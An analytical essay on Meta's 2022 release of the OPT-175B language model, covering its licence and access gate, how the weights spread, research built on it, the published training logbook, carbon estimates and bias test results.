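# Meta's OPT-175B release as an experiment in responsible openness

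## What Meta released in May 2022 and why

OPT-175B is a large language model that Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company, released on 3 May 2022. OPT stands for Open Pretrained Transformer, and 175B refers to the model's 175 billion parameters, a size Meta's researchers chose to match OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release the model itself. Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it, for noncommercial use, and published the software and working notes behind it. The company called this "responsible publication".

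### Weights, and who held them

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Giansiracusa (2022), in *In the Name of Openness*, compares it to a very fancy autocomplete that adds to a user's words by following statistical patterns from a huge collection of web pages and books. The model learns these patterns in training and stores them as numbers called weights or parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, inspect its internals and retrain it for a new purpose without its maker's involvement. Other users can only send text to the owner's servers and read what comes back, an arrangement known as API access.

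In early 2022, most outsiders could get no more than API access to a model of GPT-3's class. Giansiracusa described GPT-3 as "application open but research closed". When OpenAI (2020) launched it as a commercial service, it gave three reasons for keeping the weights: sales would help pay for its research, few organisations could run such large models anyway, and it could cut off customers who misused the service but could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to be harmful. The service began as a private trial, with a waiting list until November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up directly. By 2022, a thousand words cost between a tenth of a cent and seven cents.

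Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models, PaLM and Gopher, as Liang, Bommasani and colleagues noted in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022).

### The quarrel over GPT-2

Withholding model weights was a fairly new practice. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes open sharing as routine in the field. OpenAI broke with that routine in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time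 for a discussion.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters, followed by one with 345 million in May and one with 774 million by August. At that point, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* still left open the possibility of stopping if misuse turned up. OpenAI released the full model in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) presented the staged release as a test case for later developers. OpenAI (2024) later told a US government agency that it had seen no significant misuse during the process.

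*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them. EFF argued that withholding the model stopped independent researchers from studying those risks, while powerful actors could simply rebuild it. It wanted OpenAI to give the full model to academics, which is close to what Meta did with OPT-175B three years later. Others backed OpenAI, for example in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*.

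*OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022), the paper that accompanied Meta's release, lists several sizeable models that were already open. EleutherAI, a research collective, had released one with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. Meta itself had released dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and sparse ones of up to 1.1 trillion. These two counts are not comparable, because a dense model uses all its weights on every word and a sparse one uses only a fraction. BigScience, a project with more than 1,000 volunteers, was still working on a very large multilingual model. OPT-175B was nearly nine times the size of EleutherAI's model.

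### What was in the package

Meta released or offered the following:

- OPT-175B itself, on request. Applicants had to pass an access gate, meaning a request form and manual screening.
- Seven smaller models for anyone to download, the smallest with 125 million parameters and the largest with 30 billion. A 66-billion-parameter model followed on 23 May, as The Decoder reported in *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022). These carried the noncommercial licence too.
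- metaseq, the code for training and running the models. Meta said that 16 NVIDIA V100 graphics processors were enough to run the largest.
- The logbook, more than 100 pages of day-to-day notes on a training effort that lasted from October 2021 to January 2022.
- The paper, with a model card (a standard statement of a model's intended uses, limits and test results) and a datasheet (a standard questionnaire about the training data).

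Meta AI claimed in its announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), that nobody had before released both the trained model and the code to train and use it for a language system of this size. The claim should be limited to dense models, given Meta's own trillion-parameter sparse model. The logbook has a stronger claim to being new. Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI, called the logbook unprecedented to his knowledge in IEEE Spectrum's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022), though he also thought that releasing the model on request, for noncommercial use, "falls short of truly open".

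Meta did not distribute the training dataset. The datasheet lists 800 gigabytes of text from five publicly available collections, and its answer to whether third parties will receive the dataset is "Not at this time". Outsiders could download the source collections, but to get the same corpus they would have had to repeat Meta's selection, cleaning and removal of duplicates, without Meta's copy to check the result against.

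### Meta's case for release

Meta's argument has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

Meta AI wrote that restricted access had kept researchers from understanding how and why large language models work, and so from making progress on bias and toxicity. Taken literally, this goes too far, since academics at the University of Washington and elsewhere already had results from studying GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers. But the OPT paper contains a good example of how hard it is to study a model's harms without its weights. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3 through the API and found it worse than OPT-175B at recognising hate speech, but they could only guess why. One possibility was that OpenAI had added safety controls around the original model, which an outside tester could not see or switch off. Liang and colleagues agree that weights permit deeper research, such as work on new ways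 of retraining a model. They also point out that a developer can host the weights on its own machines and let researchers work there under supervision. Meta did not mention this option in its announcement.

Only rich laboratories can train such models; Meta's own run occupied 992 high-end processors. Meta concluded that without a release, only those with the capital to train models could work on detecting and reducing their harms. But running a model also costs money. Joelle Pineau, then a managing director at Meta AI, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers could build on OPT "on a relatively modest compute budget". Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in *GPT-Free*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said he would love to use OPT-175B but that few research labs had the infrastructure. The smaller models helped somewhat, at least for questions that do not depend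 on the largest scale.

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that sharing one model would save computing and carbon, since every attempt to replicate a model of this size adds to the total. (OPT-175B was itself a replication of a model OpenAI would not share.) This argument is hard to reconcile with the premise that only a few rich laboratories can afford to train such a model. If that is true, only those laboratories can save anything by not training one, and the noncommercial licence gave them little reason to use Meta's. Meta also made the better argument that researchers can compare their results when they have all studied the same model.

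Zhang and colleagues argued that the research community as a whole should define harm, bias and toxicity, and that it could do so only if it had models to study. Liang and colleagues accepted the value of wide access but denied that it amounts to democracy, which they described as "an institutional design for collective governance". They proposed a review board, with at least three reviewers, including the developer, assessing a short proposal from each researcher. The developer would make the final decision, and any departure from the board's advice would be open to view. Under Meta's arrangement, Meta decided alone. Giansiracusa, who leaned towards Meta's approach, thought that no one could keep the technology secret forever. On fears of cheap misinformation, he added that GPT-3's prices were already very low.

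Meta still did not think everybody should have the largest model. Zhang and colleagues judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and wanted researchers to measure its limitations before companies built on it. Pineau gave a more personal reason for the release in an MIT Technology Review article that Martin reposted as *Meta has built a massive new language AI*. She said it was "a no-brainer" because many of her colleagues had been university researchers and knew the gap between universities and industry. She expected outsiders to build translation systems and chatbots with OPT, and also to "pull it apart", because she thought scrutiny should not happen only inside closed laboratories.

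### The guidance Meta cited

Meta said it was following two pieces of published guidance. The first was *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. It contains six recommendations, and Zhang and colleagues cite those for individual researchers. According to these, researchers should report what their work contributes, why they did it, what its downstream consequences might be, and how much computing it used. They should also regularly discuss consequences with colleagues.

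The OPT paper is clear about motive and computing, and the logbook goes well beyond what the Partnership asked for. The acknowledgements also thank Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, the Stanford researchers who proposed the review board two weeks later, for conversations about responsible release. The paper covers consequences less thoroughly. The Partnership wanted researchers to concentrate on what their own work newly makes possible. Zhang and colleagues write frankly about toxic and false output, but their section on release never considers what a malicious person could do with a copy of the weights but not with paid access to GPT-3. The Partnership's recommendations concern what authors report and don't ask anyone to release weights.

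The second source was NIST, the US government's standards institute, which published Special Publication 1270 on bias in AI. Meta cited Section 3.4, which covers governance inside organisations. NIST asks them to monitor deployed systems for bias, give users a way to report errors and seek redress, and write down policies and procedures. It also calls for thorough documentation, a named team or person accountable for problems, experts with enough authority to challenge design decisions, and channels for sharing information about harmful incidents.

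NIST's guidance fits the release only loosely. The model card and datasheet are the kind of documentation NIST had in mind, and the card even lists the authors' email addresses, which NIST recommends because it makes oversight easier. But Meta could not monitor a model on someone else's computer, and an email address is a modest form of redress. NIST was writing about systems in use, though, and Meta had not put OPT-175B into any product. The guidance supports Meta's decision to document the model but has very little bearing on its decision to share it.

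### What Meta stood to gain

Journalists saw other reasons for the release. The Next Web's *Meta’s free GPT-3 replica exposes the business benefits of AI transparency* (2022) observed that outside experts would look for flaws and fixes without pay, and that a show of openness might reduce complaints about Meta's secrecy. *GPT-Free* mentioned the criticism Meta was facing over hatred and misinformation. It also saw a recruiting benefit, because young engineers who worked with OPT would already know the company's coding practices, and described the release as "a shot at OpenAI". Giansiracusa also took the O in OPT as a jab at OpenAI. WHYY's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists’ concerns* described Meta as trying to catch up with Google and OpenAI.

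Most of this is plausible inference by outsiders. The closest thing to inside evidence is Pineau's admission to IEEE Spectrum that many groups within Meta deal with text and that there was a lot of interest in using OPT-175B commercially. The Decoder suggested that faster research on bias and toxicity would help Meta use such models sooner for content moderation and voice assistants. A commercial motive is a reason to look at the release's results as well as the intentions behind it, though it does not make the argument for release wrong.

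### Four expectations

Meta's statements contain at least four predictions that later events could bear out or contradict:

1. Access will produce research on harms. Zhang and colleagues gave "Responsible AI research" as a main reason for sharing the weights. The evidence to look for is work that found or reduced a harm and needed the weights to do it.
2. The gate and the licence will limit misuse. Meta AI said it chose a noncommercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Leaks or harmful uses would count against this, although an absence of reports is weak evidence, since Meta could not see what people did with their copies.
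3. The documentation will help others to build models. Meta published its notes so that researchers could build on its work more easily, and later teams may or may not have used them.
4. The release will help the field to agree on release norms. Meta hoped that OPT-175B would help the community "collectively design responsible release strategies", at a time when the leading laboratories all had different policies.

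Meta set no measures of success for any of these. Its announcement and paper contain no target for the number or kind of studies, no level of misuse that would have led the company to reconsider, and no date for reviewing the outcome.

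## Who could get the weights, on what terms, and what they did with them

Meta released OPT-175B under a licence and required people to request access. The licence also covered the smaller models, but people could download those without telling Meta who they were.

### The licence

ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License 2022* (2022) reproduces the full licence. Users may copy, modify and distribute the model free of charge, but only for "non-commercial research purposes". The licence bans commercial and production use, military and nuclear work, biometric processing, and surveillance, including research on surveillance. Users must also obey the law, including European and Californian privacy rules, and may not obtain the model from a country under a US embargo.

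The bans extend to modified versions of the model and to "any data produced by the Software", so a company could not sell product descriptions written by OPT-175B. The licence never mentions spam, disinformation or impersonation, which were OpenAI's main worries about GPT-2. The restriction to research would exclude most such uses, but only by implication. The licence also does not ban what it calls "high-risk use", where a fault could seriously injure someone, but users who choose it do so at their own risk and agree to take precautions.

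The rules on redistribution are looser than one would expect for a model with screened access. A licence holder cannot transfer or sublicense the rights, but the licence explicitly lets them distribute copies for research if they include the licence and a copyright notice. No clause requires the recipient to have passed Meta's screening. The wording also leaves room for Meta to argue that giving a stranger a copy does not serve the holder's own research, which is all the licence allows.

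A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically, and Meta can also end anyone's licence at any time by giving notice, without a reason. Meta could then take the user to court in California. Users also agree to cover Meta's losses from claims arising from their use of the model. But the licence does not require former users to delete their files, and it gives Meta no right to inspect machines or demand reports that might reveal a breach.

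These terms fall well short of open source, which lets anyone use, study, change and share a system for any purpose. Meta did make most of the metaseq code open source, under the permissive MIT licence, as GitHub's *Metaseq* shows. The two sets of terms were easy to confuse. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, at first labelled OPT-30B as MIT-licensed, which wrongly implied that commercial use was allowed. It corrected the label after a user pointed out the discrepancy in Hugging Face's *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

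### BLOOM's alternative

In July 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Anyone could download it, and companies could use it. The licence also let users run the model as an online service for others and share copies, modified or not, provided that they avoided a list of banned uses. These include giving medical advice and publishing machine-written text without labelling it as such. RAIL, an initiative that promotes such licences and helped to write this one, calls these bans use-based restrictions.

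BLOOM's licence isn't open source either, because it still forbids some purposes. The restrictions can also affect harmless work. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, yjernite wrote that the terms came out of several conversations among BigScience participants, and the project invited comments. One researcher replied that the disclosure rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. A notice that a machine wrote the text would make readers more likely to suspect a hidden message.

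BigScience's licence fits the aim of preventing misuse more closely, since it prohibits specific harmful uses and allows harmless commercial use. Meta's ban on all commercial use makes more sense as a way to allow time for the testing that Zhang and colleagues wanted done first. Neither licence could physically stop someone with a private copy from breaking its terms.

### How an application worked

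Meta explained the process, and gave its only detailed access figures, in Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), published on 26 July:

1. The applicant filled in a request form.
2. Meta gave high priority to people who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at a university or industry research lab, and described their intended research in detail.
3. Staff checked each form by hand to see whether the information was consistent and accurate.
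4. Successful applicants received a download link.

The download needed further processing before the model could run. Under the instructions for Alpa, an open-source project for running large models, users download 992 separate files and merge them, which takes about 700 gigabytes of RAM at its peak.

Meta described the manual check as a way to verify that applicants were who they said they were, and did not say that staff assessed the risks of the proposed research. The priority rules also fit poorly with Meta's wish for a greater "diversity of voices". Government and civil society organisations were eligible, but an address at one of them did not count towards priority, and the rules did not favour newcomers with no publications.

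Within 12 weeks of the launch, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access, and Meta had granted it to 668 "entities" in 49 countries. These included about 300 universities and 80 industry research labs. Meta did not describe the other nearly 290 recipients, over 40% of the total.

Meta's figures of 4,500 requests and 668 grants don't give an acceptance rate, because Meta counted requests from individuals and institutions together but counted grants by entity. If ten people at one university applied and Meta approved the university once, that could be ten requests and one grant, so the share of applicants who got the model may have been well above the just under 15% that the two figures imply. Meta was also granting access gradually, and did not say how many of the other applicants it had refused and how many were still waiting. Some may never have heard back. An applicant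 with a Nanjing University address complained on GitHub, some time after March 2023, that more than a week had passed without any acknowledgement.

### Ways around the gate

People who only wanted to use OPT-175B soon no longer needed Meta's approval, because Alpa put a free version online that would continue any text a visitor typed in. Alpa's *Free, Unlimited OPT-175B Text Generation* carried the warning "No safety measures are in place as a free service." A tutorial at the machine learning conference ICML (2022) advertised the demo with "no credit card needed!" In September, Synced's *Using State-Of-The-Art AI Models for Free* (2022) promoted a second free service, from the software project Colossal-AI, which required no registration. The article said that every developer could build on Meta's models and did not mention the noncommercial licence.

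Meta knew about Alpa, because its page for the metaseq code recommended Alpa's software for running OPT-175B. Recommending the software is not the same as approving the public demo, but the demo is unlikely to have surprised Meta. Meta screened professors who wanted to study the model, while members of the public could generate text with it through the demo without any screening. OpenAI knew who its customers were and could close their accounts, whereas the power to cut off users of the OPT-175B demo belonged to whoever ran it.

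The weights also appear to have become public. By autumn 2023 a user called Neko-Institute-of-Science had posted files labelled as the OPT-175B weights on Hugging Face, under the title *OPT-175B-NumPy*. The uploader reported using about 600 gigabytes of hard-disk space in place of memory to convert them on home hardware. If the label is correct, anyone with enough disk space could now get the largest OPT model. Whether this counts as a leak depends partly on the licence's ambiguous redistribution clause, and the uploader did include the licence. No record has turned up of Meta objecting, or of publicity like that which followed the leak of its later model LLaMA.

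No documented case of someone misusing OPT-175B has turned up. This is mildly reassuring, but misuse such as spam would be hard to trace to OPT-175B because the text does not show which model generated it. If Meta had discovered a serious problem, it could have stopped sending out links to the weights and revoked licences, but it could not have erased the copies that hundreds of organisations already held.

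### Objections to the gate and the licence

Some critics thought the access restrictions hardly mattered, because so few researchers had the hardware to run the model. Each of the 175 billion parameters takes up two bytes, so the weights alone need 350 gigabytes of graphics memory. Meta AI called 16 V100 processors sufficient, which is true of the 32-gigabyte version, with 512 gigabytes in total, but not of the 16-gigabyte version, with only 256. The model would need 22 of the smaller version, according to Alpa. A well-funded university group might have had these, but most researchers would have had to rent them or share.

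Later software reduced the hardware needed to run OPT-175B. *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) ran it on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card by moving the weights between the card, ordinary memory and disk. The system produced about one token (a word or part of a word) per second in total, and only when it worked on 144 pieces of text at once. That was fast enough to run a large test overnight but too slow for conversation.

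The commercial ban also drew complaints. Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, told IEEE Spectrum that he supported commercial access to at least the smaller models. Meta's argument for caution is much weaker for these. The smallest OPT model was about the same size as the smallest GPT-2, which companies had been free to use since 2019, so keeping start-ups from using it probably prevented little misuse.

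One commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News wanted to download the model and "mess around with it a bit", and asked why this required a request. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, supported some screening but objected to each company setting its own rules. They argued that one developer's careless release could harm everyone, and that developers who worked separately would each have to discover the same dangers for themselves. They proposed a review board that would require applicants to explain how they planned to manage ethical and security risks, and people outside the company would read the explanations. They also wanted developers to widen access in stages, each depending on conditions such as passing a safety test. Meta said it would expand access over time but did not publish any such conditions.

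The board would have struggled with the volume of requests, though. With three reviewers for each application, 4,500 requests would have meant 13,500 reviews in Meta's first 12 weeks. Liang and colleagues did suggest starting small. Meta said in July 2022 that it was working with the Partnership on AI on industry-wide norms for releasing models, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that discussions of safe release still had no standards body and no default organiser.

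According to Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models*, Joelle Pineau, who had defended the release for Meta, later argued that responsible companies should "aim for extreme transparency". Meta was far more transparent about the training process than about how it decided who could get the weights. It never published a list of recipients or its reasons for turning people down.

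Another objection is that open weights help people who want to do harm. Liang and colleagues warned that even a release aimed at researchers could let someone deploy a model without safeguards. *Runaway LLaMA*, a 2023 news item from DeepLearning.AI, replied that open models such as BLOOM had so far done much more good than harm, and pointed out that bad actors would use leaked weights while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence. This is a weakness of relying on a licence, but it does not show that the weights are harmless. For OPT-175B, the better reply is that abusers had easier options in 2022. GPT-3 was cheap and needed no hardware, and OPT-30B was free to download. That reply would not work for a model much more capable than the alternatives.

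### What researchers did with the models

Meta's main stated purpose was research on harms. Liang, Bommasani, Lee and colleagues at Stanford (2022) carried out the most substantial outside evaluation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which covered 30 language models, including OPT-175B and OPT-66B. Developers had been choosing their own tests, and the average model had results for about 18% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news. The HELM team raised this to 96%, using the same method for every model. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The public could not download the weights of any of the three most accurate models, though the team thought that OPT-175B and other recent open models had narrowed the gap.

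HELM is good evidence for the value of access to models, but not specifically of access to their weights. The team put the same questions to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft through APIs. HELM could have included OPT-175B even if Meta had offered it only through an API.

Compression research did need the weights. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for storing each weight in three or four bits instead of 16. Simply rounding every weight loses too much information, so GPTQ rounds the weights in a layer a few at a time and, after each step, adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. It estimates these adjustments from a small sample of text. Compressing OPT-175B this way took about four hours on one processor.

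The researchers measured the loss in quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The original OPT-175B scored 8.34 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. With GPTQ it scored 8.37 at four bits and 8.68 at three, whereas plain rounding to three bits raised perplexity into the thousands and made the model useless. At three bits the weights take up about 66 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single high-end processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which also addressed the complaint about hardware in a practical way.

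In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) instead removed half of OPT-175B's weights without retraining it, and its perplexity on the same articles fell slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21. They repeated the test across the OPT family and found that removing weights generally did less harm to larger models. Meta had released models in many sizes so that people could study the effect of scale, and Frantar and Alistarh did so as part of their research on efficiency.

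There seems to be no published count of OPT studies by topic, so we can only estimate the balance between research on harms and research on efficiency. One hint is Meta's July list of what applicants wanted to do, which has 11 entries, including protein design, mathematical proofs, quantum physics and translation for languages with little available text. Only two entries, moderating online platforms and "Bias analysis in survey interview research", have much to do with harm, and the second may well refer to bias in interviews rather than in the model. Meta picked these examples from proposals, so they are not a tally of finished work, but it had good reason to feature research on toxicity or bias in OPT-175B if there was much of it.

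Some safety research used OPT, but not necessarily the access-restricted 175B model. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to identify machine-written text. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers do not notice the difference, but a detector programmed with the rule can count the green tokens. With one typical setting, the detector caught about 98% of watermarked passages of around 200 tokens and wrongly flagged none of the roughly 500 human-written ones. The experiment required control over how the model chose its tokens, which access to the weights provides. The researchers ran it mainly on OPT-1.3B, which anyone could download.

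People were also still downloading the smaller models in August 2026, when the download page for the 66-billion-parameter model by Zhang and colleagues showed 3,829 downloads in the previous month.

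## The training logbook and the model documentation

Anyone could read the logbook from the day of the release, without applying for access. The engineers on duty wrote its 114 pages as training went on, adding new entries at the top. Zhang and colleagues credit ten people with training and monitoring the model. They point out that papers usually leave out the kind of detail the logbook records, probably because nobody can afford to test which improvised changes mattered.

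### Broken machines

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 NVIDIA A100 processors in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Over two months, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones, and resumed from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model).

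Zhang and colleagues estimate roughly, from the gap between the number of machines removed and the number of manual restarts, that another 70 or more restarts happened automatically. Together with the manual restarts, that is nearly two a day. Assuming the usual eight A100s per machine, the run needed 124 machines, so the team removed almost as many as it was using at any one time.

Human error caused some failures. One Hacker News reader picked out a logbook entry reporting that the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to add spare machines.

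Large training runs still break down often, but engineers have automated more of the recovery. A talk on sam.onl (2026) compares OPT's figures with those for Meta's Llama 3 405B. The Llama run had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 newer processors, and it recovered automatically from 99% of the failures. Its failure rate per processor was roughly a quarter of OPT's, if both teams counted failures in the same way.

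### When the loss climbed

Another problem, loss divergence, came from the model's own behaviour. During training, software measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the change. The loss can diverge if the changes are too large, because the model gets worse, produces even larger gradients and gets worse again.

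The team's main remedy was to restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. They chose the checkpoint by looking at a scaling factor used in 16-bit training. Very small gradients become zero at that precision, so the software first multiplies the loss by this factor, and reduces the factor whenever a number becomes too large to store. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the factor fell sharply towards zero and the outputs of the model's last layer surged. They therefore restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and the outputs went on to shrink.

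Meta's team also used gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. For example, the software divides a gradient of length 3 by 3 if the limit is 1.0, and by 10 if the limit is 0.3. Early in the final run, the team lowered the limit from 1.0 to 0.3 and found that this helped with stability.

In October 2021, the engineers made ten trial runs and found a bug in the code that splits the model across processors. They also found stray escape characters in the training data. The model had learned to predict these characters, which lowered its loss without teaching it much about language. The team's worst stretch came in November. They fixed the data and started Run 11 with settings they thought reasonable, including a learning rate five times GPT-3's, but the run became unstable within a few hundred steps.

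Meta's team cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value, tightened gradient clipping twice and tried skipping batches of text that produced large gradients. They then replaced GELU, one of the model's mathematical functions, with a simpler one, because GELU's formula contains a cubed term that might have been magnifying large values. Training continued, but they could not tell whether the model was learning anything. In mid-November they gave up on these settings and began Run 12, with settings copied as closely as they could from GPT-3 and from NVIDIA's published code.

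Run 12 had its own problems, and at one point the team tried to change the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They were using AdamW, whose basic step is

change = −η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is normally a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The engineers wanted to try plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which simply multiplies the current gradient by the learning rate. They thought they could imitate it without replacing AdamW. If they turned off the averaging in m and set ε to 100, √v would hardly matter, and every step would be about 100 times too small. Raising η a hundredfold would correct for that.

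After six of these runs, the team found that the averaging had never been turned off, so the results were worthless. They then tried real SGD. It did not help either, but a bug had disabled one of the intended settings and the learning rate was probably too low. They went back to AdamW and spent the rest of the run mostly lowering the learning rate, from 9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ in several steps, with one increase.

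The paper covers the episode in one line, reporting that the team switched to SGD, progress "plateaued quickly", and they switched back. The team never gave SGD a fair test, but a reader could easily conclude from this line that it does not work for a model this large. This is a good argument for publishing working notes as well as papers.

### Computing time and carbon

The project's chronicles, a set of progress updates that Meta published with the logbook, put the total computation at 4.30 × 10²³ operations. The paper gives a speed of up to 147 trillion operations a second for each processor. We can use these figures to estimate how long the training would have taken if nothing had gone wrong:

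- 992 processors × 1.47 × 10¹⁴ operations a second = 1.46 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- 4.30 × 10²³ ÷ 1.46 × 10¹⁷ = about 2.95 million seconds, or 34 days

The team had planned for at least 33 days of training, but the chronicles date it from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, 63 days counting both ends. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has said it took 56 days. The seven-day difference is probably Run 11, since 56 days before 6 January is 11 November, about when Run 12 began.

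On these figures, the cluster did between 54% and 61% of the work it could have done. Restarts and repeated work account for much of the loss, but some of it may come from slower running, since 147 trillion was a top speed. One reader in nharada's discussion concluded from the logbook that even this well-resourced team was more than halfway through the project before it could fully use its computing power.

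Zhang and colleagues estimate that OPT-175B caused 75 tons of carbon emissions, compared with 500 tons for GPT-3. In a footnote, they estimate that the total is roughly twice as high when it includes preliminary experiments, the smaller models and downtime. This would raise it from 15% to about 30% of GPT-3's figure.

It is fairer to compare OPT-175B's 75 tons of carbon emissions with GPT-3's 500 if GPT-3's figure covers only its final training run. But then the claim should also be about the final run, and the paper's abstract says the model took a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint "to develop". The headline figure leaves out the computing used for research and development. Meta AI complained in its announcement that most laboratories leave this out, and said it could be ten times as much as the final training.

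OPT-175B produced less carbon than GPT-3 on either count, if the estimates are roughly right. It is less clear how much of the difference is due to Meta's engineering. Meta AI reported running its processors about 17% faster than NVIDIA's researchers had on similar hardware, but that explains little of a sevenfold difference. Newer processors probably explain more, and the source of the electricity may matter too. Zhang and colleagues do not break down the difference, and they warn that there is no standard method for calculating these emissions.

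### Who learned from the logbook

The logbook got a warmer reception than the access rules. Sameer Singh told IEEE Spectrum that information about the process might be more useful to researchers than the model itself, and hoped that this kind of openness would become normal. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who often criticises how companies build language models, said "I applaud the transparency here" in the article that Martin reposted. nharada called the notes "the true secret sauce" in the discussion. A student whose machine learning teacher had stressed the importance of keeping a logbook shared Meta's as an example in *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

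The Next Web's *Don’t expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* (2022) argued that small laboratories can't afford the crashes, restarts and adjustments, which cost money and need highly technical staff. This is right about training a model of OPT's size in 2022, but a group training a smaller model could still learn from Meta's mistakes. Meta AI said in July 2022 that it hoped the notes would help newcomers.

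The engineers often changed several things at once and had no second cluster for comparison runs, so the logbook is better evidence of what went wrong than of which remedy worked. Some of the lessons were also specific to NVIDIA's A100 processor, and in a talk at Stanford the team said it expected to repeat its trial and error on the next one. Asked what they would do differently, team members ranked using far more training data above choosing better settings.

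Meta was not the first to publish such a record. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logbooks, includes BigScience's notes from its 2021 experiments with a 108-billion-parameter model and its later notes on BLOOM. The OPT paper links to BigScience's charts for BLOOM, which were online two months before that model was finished. Outsiders could follow BLOOM's training as it happened, whereas Meta published its notes four months after its run ended. Connor Leahy therefore went too far in calling the OPT logbook unprecedented, unless he meant unprecedented for a large company.

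BigScience's contributors also explained their methods in a more orderly way. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes the hardware and software used to train BLOOM for three and a half months on 384 A100s. It argues that people often complain about unreleased models but rarely notice how much knowledge about training stays hidden.

Other developers have continued the practice, and some have gone further:

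- The team behind GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model, published its log in both languages in 2022.
- The Allen Institute for AI put training charts online for one of its OLMo models. In *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, the developers explain that the loss repeatedly jumped and recovered, and blame an unlucky random choice of starting weights.
- LLM360, an open research project, released checkpoints from two loss spikes in its K2 model. As *K2 Spike 2* explains, it paired each one with a normal checkpoint from the same stage, so researchers can examine the failure itself as well as read about it.
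- Imbue, an AI company, described how it built the cluster for a 70-billion-parameter model, where one flaky connection among more than 12,000 could slow the whole run. *State of the Art*, a post about that release, suggests that nobody had offered this level of practical detail since OPT-175B.

In 2025, Marin, an open model-building project, had problems much like Meta's while training a 32-billion-parameter model. The loss jumped and did not return to its old level. The team tried skipping the step that caused the trouble and then switched to a different optimizer, which "looked great until it didn't". Marin published all this with charts.

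It is harder to show that these projects got the idea from Meta. Marin credits OLMo 2 in its notes for one method of controlling spikes, and BigScience had set an example before OPT. The clearest signs of OPT's influence are the comparison in *State of the Art* and the 2026 talk, which still showed OPT's restart figures four years later.

### The safety tests

Meta was also open about the model's faults. Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold, on several tests of bias and toxicity.

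| Test | Better score | GPT-3 (Davinci) | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech, no examples given | Higher | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Detecting racism or sexism, a few examples given | Higher | 0.672 | 0.812 |
| CrowS-Pairs, overall bias | Lower | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet, combined score | Higher | 60.8 | 60.0 |

CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence. A model with no preference would score 50. OPT-175B did worse than GPT-3 in seven of the nine categories, including race and gender, tied on disability, and did better on religion.

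StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotype (S) and how often it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one (L), both as percentages. It combines them as L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50, so a perfect model scores 100. OPT-175B preferred stereotypes slightly less often than GPT-3 (59.9% against 60.8%), but it also preferred meaningful sentences less often (74.8% against 77.6%), so their combined scores were almost equal.

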